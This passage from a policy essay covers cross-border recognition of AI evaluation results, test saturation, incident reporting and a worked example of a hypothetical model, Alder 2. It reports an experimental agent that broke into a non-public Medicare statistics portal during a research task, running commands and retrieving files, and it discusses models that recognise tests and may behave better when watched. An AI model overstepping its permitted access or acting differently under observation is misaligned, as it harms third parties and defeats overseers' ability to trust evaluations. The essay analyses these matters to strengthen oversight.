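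This kind of certification would be efficient because one decision would cover every developer in a country. It could also make governments regulate when they would prefer not to. But it would assess Britain's system rather than Alder 2 itself, and a well-run system can still produce a bad test, so Canada would need most of the clauses above anyway.

A second set of proposals would have the safety institutes lead the writing of standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships. The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who are broadly aligned, could move quickly and have the expertise, but other countries might not regard their standards as legitimate. According to the paper, this group is best suited to setting safety thresholds. A group built around the United States and China would be slower, and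 could start with plans for responding to incidents. A global group like the ISO/IEC committee on AI would have the most legitimacy, but would be the slowest and have the least expertise.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for technical work that even rivals could share. Such cooperation could make everyone's models more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a hidden flaw in shared tools. The paper concludes that shared protocols and research on verification, which means checking that another party is doing what it promised, may be particularly suitable. One precedent it cites is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with standardised sensors and could inspect the aircraft first. An American and a Chinese team could likewise agree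 on how to run a test without showing each other the questions or the results.

These proposals mostly serve different purposes. Technical protocols and standards would supply the methods that a recognition arrangement needs, and certification of countries would add a penalty for those that refuse to regulate. The institution proposed in the Call for Control could do some of both, depending on the powers its members gave it.

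### Four objections

Critics of recognition fear that countries will converge on the lowest standard. If Canada accepts only data, it keeps its own risk limit, but a developer might still choose the evaluator who is worst at getting models to perform. Suppose three approved teams would score the same model at 24%, 35% and 41%. The developer will pick the first and pass under Canada's limit of 30%. Canada can prevent this by requiring developers to disclose every evaluation and by acting on the highest valid score. The objection applies more strongly to certification of countries, because dozens of governments would have to agree on a single pass mark, and most would want one they could meet.

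Countries give up little sovereignty under an arrangement for data, since the receiving regulator can reject a result, order a different test or ban the model. They would give up much more under certification, because foreign inspectors would judge a country's laws and its neighbours might block its trade. Defenders of certification can reply that states already accept this in aviation, but the United States, which would have to enforce the chip controls, has shown little interest in letting outsiders judge its oversight of AI. For most other countries, the more immediate threat to sovereignty is that Washington can cut off access to the models.

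Countries without institutes have good reason to worry about being left out. The Call for Control says every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and recipient membership would give Kenya or South Africa evidence they could not afford to produce. They would still have no say over which languages or local systems the tests cover unless the founders gave them a vote on the annexes. Belfield's chip agreement could be harsher on them, because a country with no AI regulator might lose access to advanced chips even if it had never trained a frontier model. Belfield would balance this by having the international agency promote research and share benefits as well as monitor compliance. That help should arrive before any ban on chips takes effect.

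The strongest objection is that recognition would fix methods too early. Standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, but a hacking test can become too easy within months. Developers will also train for a test if they know that passing it gives them access to several markets. Keeping the test in an annex that technical staff can replace deals with much of this, but Canada's 30% limit refers to the old tasks and may be far too lax or too strict for the new ones. Before retiring a test, the institutes should therefore run the old and new versions on the same few models, so that each country can work out its limit on the new scale.

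## Deciding whether a recognised result still holds

When Canada accepted the British score for Alder 2, the test was only a few weeks old. A year later the score could be badly wrong, even if the British team made no mistakes.

A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters without changing its name, and attackers improve their methods in the meantime. A certifier therefore can't expect a model's test result to last as long as a kettle's, since the factory keeps making the same kettle and people keep using it to boil water. Developers now update models weekly, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, so an annual certificate quickly goes out of date.

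A regulator with an old result therefore needs to check whether the test measures the risk it is meant to (construct validity), whether the score predicts what the model does in use (external validity), and whether people are still using the system that the evaluators tested.

### Faulty and saturated tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how a popular test can fail on construct validity. Models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and hidden test cases check each repair. Before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500. In February 2026 the company recommended a different test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, and the company's audit found flawed test cases in at least 59.4%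 of the 138 problems examined.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not reliably solved them in 64 runs, and such problems are more likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and any model that scored higher would probably have memorised some answers. In that case, no model could reach a regulator's limit of 90% through skill alone.

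The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, has become outdated quickly too. In eight months, the share of its 731 public tasks that frontier models could solve rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. At that pace, a test is useful for about a year, because once the best models solve nearly every task, they get similar scores even if one is much more capable than another. OpenAI has since also audited SWE-Bench Pro for faults.

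Three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, so careful review before release is not enough. Regulators also need a way to correct a result after accepting it.

### Behaviour outside the test

A sound test can still be a poor guide to how an AI system performs in use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI website, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. This can happen because scores are inflated or the test environment differs from real conditions.

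An incident in Australia shows how large the difference can be. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A hacking test could have shown that the model was able to do this, but not that it would do so to answer a question about skin medicine.

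Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Developers have since released more capable models, so these figures may understate the problem today.

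A model's good behaviour is harder to interpret when it recognises that it is being tested, although this recognition does not prove that it changes its behaviour. An outside researcher who examined GPT-5 complained that the model regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations, so the researcher could not easily tell whether it was being honest or trying to pass. A campaign group quoted the comment in EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025).

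Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, evaluators will see a rate of 7% (0.7 × 10%). If it recognises 90%, they will see 1%, a tenth of the true rate. An institute can reduce this error by testing with tasks taken from real use, but it can't rule it out.

### A different system under the same name

The British team tested Alder 2 from 8 to 26 March. If the developer updated the model every week, it would have released two or three new versions before the testers finished. Most small updates probably have little effect on hacking skill, but a regulator can't identify the exceptions from version numbers.

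Canada could rerun some of the original tasks on the current system. Twenty tasks would usually reveal a jump from 35% to 80%, but could easily miss a rise from 35% to 45%. A quick rerun can therefore show that a result has expired, but is weaker evidence that it still holds.

Access and safeguards matter as much as the model version. The model that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. A regulator who had relied on a test of those products would have learned little about the internal model.

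### When to re-examine a result

An arrangement between regulators should list the events that reopen a recognised result and say who must report each one. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Event | Who tells whom | Deadline | What happens to the old result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Developer tells the originating regulator, which tells the receiving regulators | 20 days before a major release; on the day for a minor one | It stands for minor updates unless a quick rerun shows a change |
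| New tools or wider access | Same | 20 days before the change | It applies only to the system without them |
| Removed or weakened safeguard | Developer tells all the regulators | 20 days before a planned change; 24 hours after discovering an accidental one | Scores with filters on lapse; scores with filters off stand |
| Better elicitation method | The evaluator who finds it tells the originating regulator, which tells the others in confidence | 10 days after confirming it | The old score becomes a minimum |
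| Faulty test | The finder tells the institute that ran it, which tells everyone who holds the result | Five days after confirming the fault | The institute rescores it without the faulty tasks |
| Serious incident | Developer tells the affected organisation, that country's national contact and the originating regulator, which tells the receiving regulators | 24 hours after discovery, plus 24 hours to pass it on | Each regulator decides whether to use its safeguard clause |

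A better elicitation method can make a recognised result outdated, which is easy to overlook because the model itself hasn't changed. If a French team finds a prompt that raises Alder 2's score from 35% to 50%, attackers could have been using something similar for months. The British report would still accurately describe what the British team did, but Canada should no longer treat 35% as an estimate of what Alder 2 can do.

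Existing duties to report incidents are narrower and mostly slower. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. Signatories of the EU code promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office within five days. None of these rules requires a developer to tell a foreign government that a model has entered that government's systems.

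OpenAI has argued that neither it nor the AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had already signed the EU code. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that affect a third party, have no fixed timetable, so there is no deadline for the incidents that a foreign government most needs to hear about. When a third party is affected, OpenAI promises an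 initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

### What delay cost in the Medicare case

OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Period | What happened | Days |
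|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | 55 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 5 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach as minor in terms of personal privacy. But the flaw remained open for 89 days to anyone else who found it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after its detection and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI knew about the flaw for 29 days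 without disclosing it, which is about 70 times as long as attackers now need by Burke's figure.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The extra time did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI's September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An early notice followed by corrections would have served Australia better.

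OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, a public address for security tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which would need to reconsider any evaluation of OpenAI's models, heard nothing until 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it. Notices should therefore go to a named contact who is responsible for alerting both the cybersecurity agency and the institute.

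A 24-hour rule would have cut the 89 days only to about 61 because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, as in the Hugging Face breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents and is reviewing test records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

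On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies will have to report such behaviour immediately. The recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is weaker, saying only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and has not yet fixed a deadline for reports. It also expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a developer that fears a fine has a reason to prolong its investigation and delay reporting.

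### One year with Alder 2

Suppose Canada accepts the British score on day 0, and the developer updates Alder 2 three times over the following year. The percentages are the true success rates on the hacking tasks, which the regulators can learn only by testing.

| Day | What happens | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Canada accepts the British result | 35% |
| 60 | The developer retrains Alder 2 to write better prose | 35% |
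| 150 | It adds a tool that lets Alder 2 run its own programs | 52% |
| 210 | It retrains Alder 2 on programming | 65% |
| 260 | Attackers with a new prompting method use Alder 2 to break into a Canadian company | 80% with that method |

A result counts as stale here when it differs from the true rate by more than ten percentage points. A full test costs ten units and takes 20 days, while a small automated run costs one unit and gives a score the same day. The regulators learn of the incident immediately, except where the table shows otherwise. The institute starts each test early enough to finish on time under the fixed expiry dates.

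| Rule | Tests after day 0 | Cost | Days spent relying on a stale result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 12 months | One full test | 10 | 215 |
| Expiry after three months | Four full tests | 40 | 180 |
| Retest after every update or incident | Four full tests | 40 | 60 |
| As above, with 20 days' notice of updates | Four full tests | 40 | 20 |
| Weekly runs without incident alerts | 52 small runs | 52 | Up to 119 |
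| Weekly runs with incident alerts | 52 small runs and one full test | 62 | Up to 34 |

The three-month expiry costs as much as the change-based rules but leaves regulators with a stale result for at least three times as long, because its tests aren't timed to follow changes to the model. The change-based rules waste one test on the update that only improved Alder 2's prose. That seems acceptable, since nobody could be sure in advance that the update was harmless.

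Continuous retesting catches updates that the developer fails to mention, but it misses the attackers' new method because the institute keeps using its old prompts. At the usual 5% significance level, 52 weekly runs on an unchanged model would also produce two or three false alarms, and full tests after them would add 20 to 30 units to the total cost. Weekly runs would also make it harder to keep the tasks private.

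Of the good options, retesting after changes, with advance notice, uses the fewest resources, but it depends heavily on the developer. If the developer decides that the new tool is too minor to report, the stale result stays in use for 80 days instead of 20. If it reports the tool but takes 84 days to disclose the incident, as OpenAI did in Australia, the stale result stays in use for 104 days. Regulators could therefore add a small monthly test run, which uses 12 units a year, to catch unreported updates, and make results expire after 12 months in case nobody reports anything.

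### Whether verdicts can last long enough

Sceptics can argue that countries should never recognise each other's evaluation results for AI models, because a result applies to only one version of a system, and with weekly updates that version may be replaced before the test is finished. The Common Criteria had this problem with products that changed every few months.

The opposing view is that regulators need only short validity periods and shared alerts. Most updates may not affect a given risk, and in the example above, a good notification rule kept the result usable for 345 of 365 days. Regulators already rely on device audits and aircraft approvals that later events can overturn, as long as someone tells them about those events.

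How long to rely on a recognised result depends on how close the model is to the limit. Suppose a small model fails all 60 hacking tasks. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 5%, so it would have to improve greatly to reach the British limit of 50%. Canada could safely accept a British finding that this model is below the limit, and keep relying on it through several minor updates. For Alder 2, the confidence interval already reached 48% in March, and one new tool took it over the limit, so a finding on Alder 2 should lapse with the next significant change.

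Frontier models are more likely to be near a limit, so the sceptics are right about many of the verdicts that regulators would most like to share. Their argument is much weaker when applied to sharing data, because a dated score for an identified version remains true of that version and gives the next team a basis for comparison. Recognising either verdicts or data requires prompt alerts, and the Medicare case suggests that regulators should not rely on voluntary alerts. Until developers have a legal duty to notify foreign regulators, Canada could write that duty into its access agreements and stop relying on results from any developer that breaks it.
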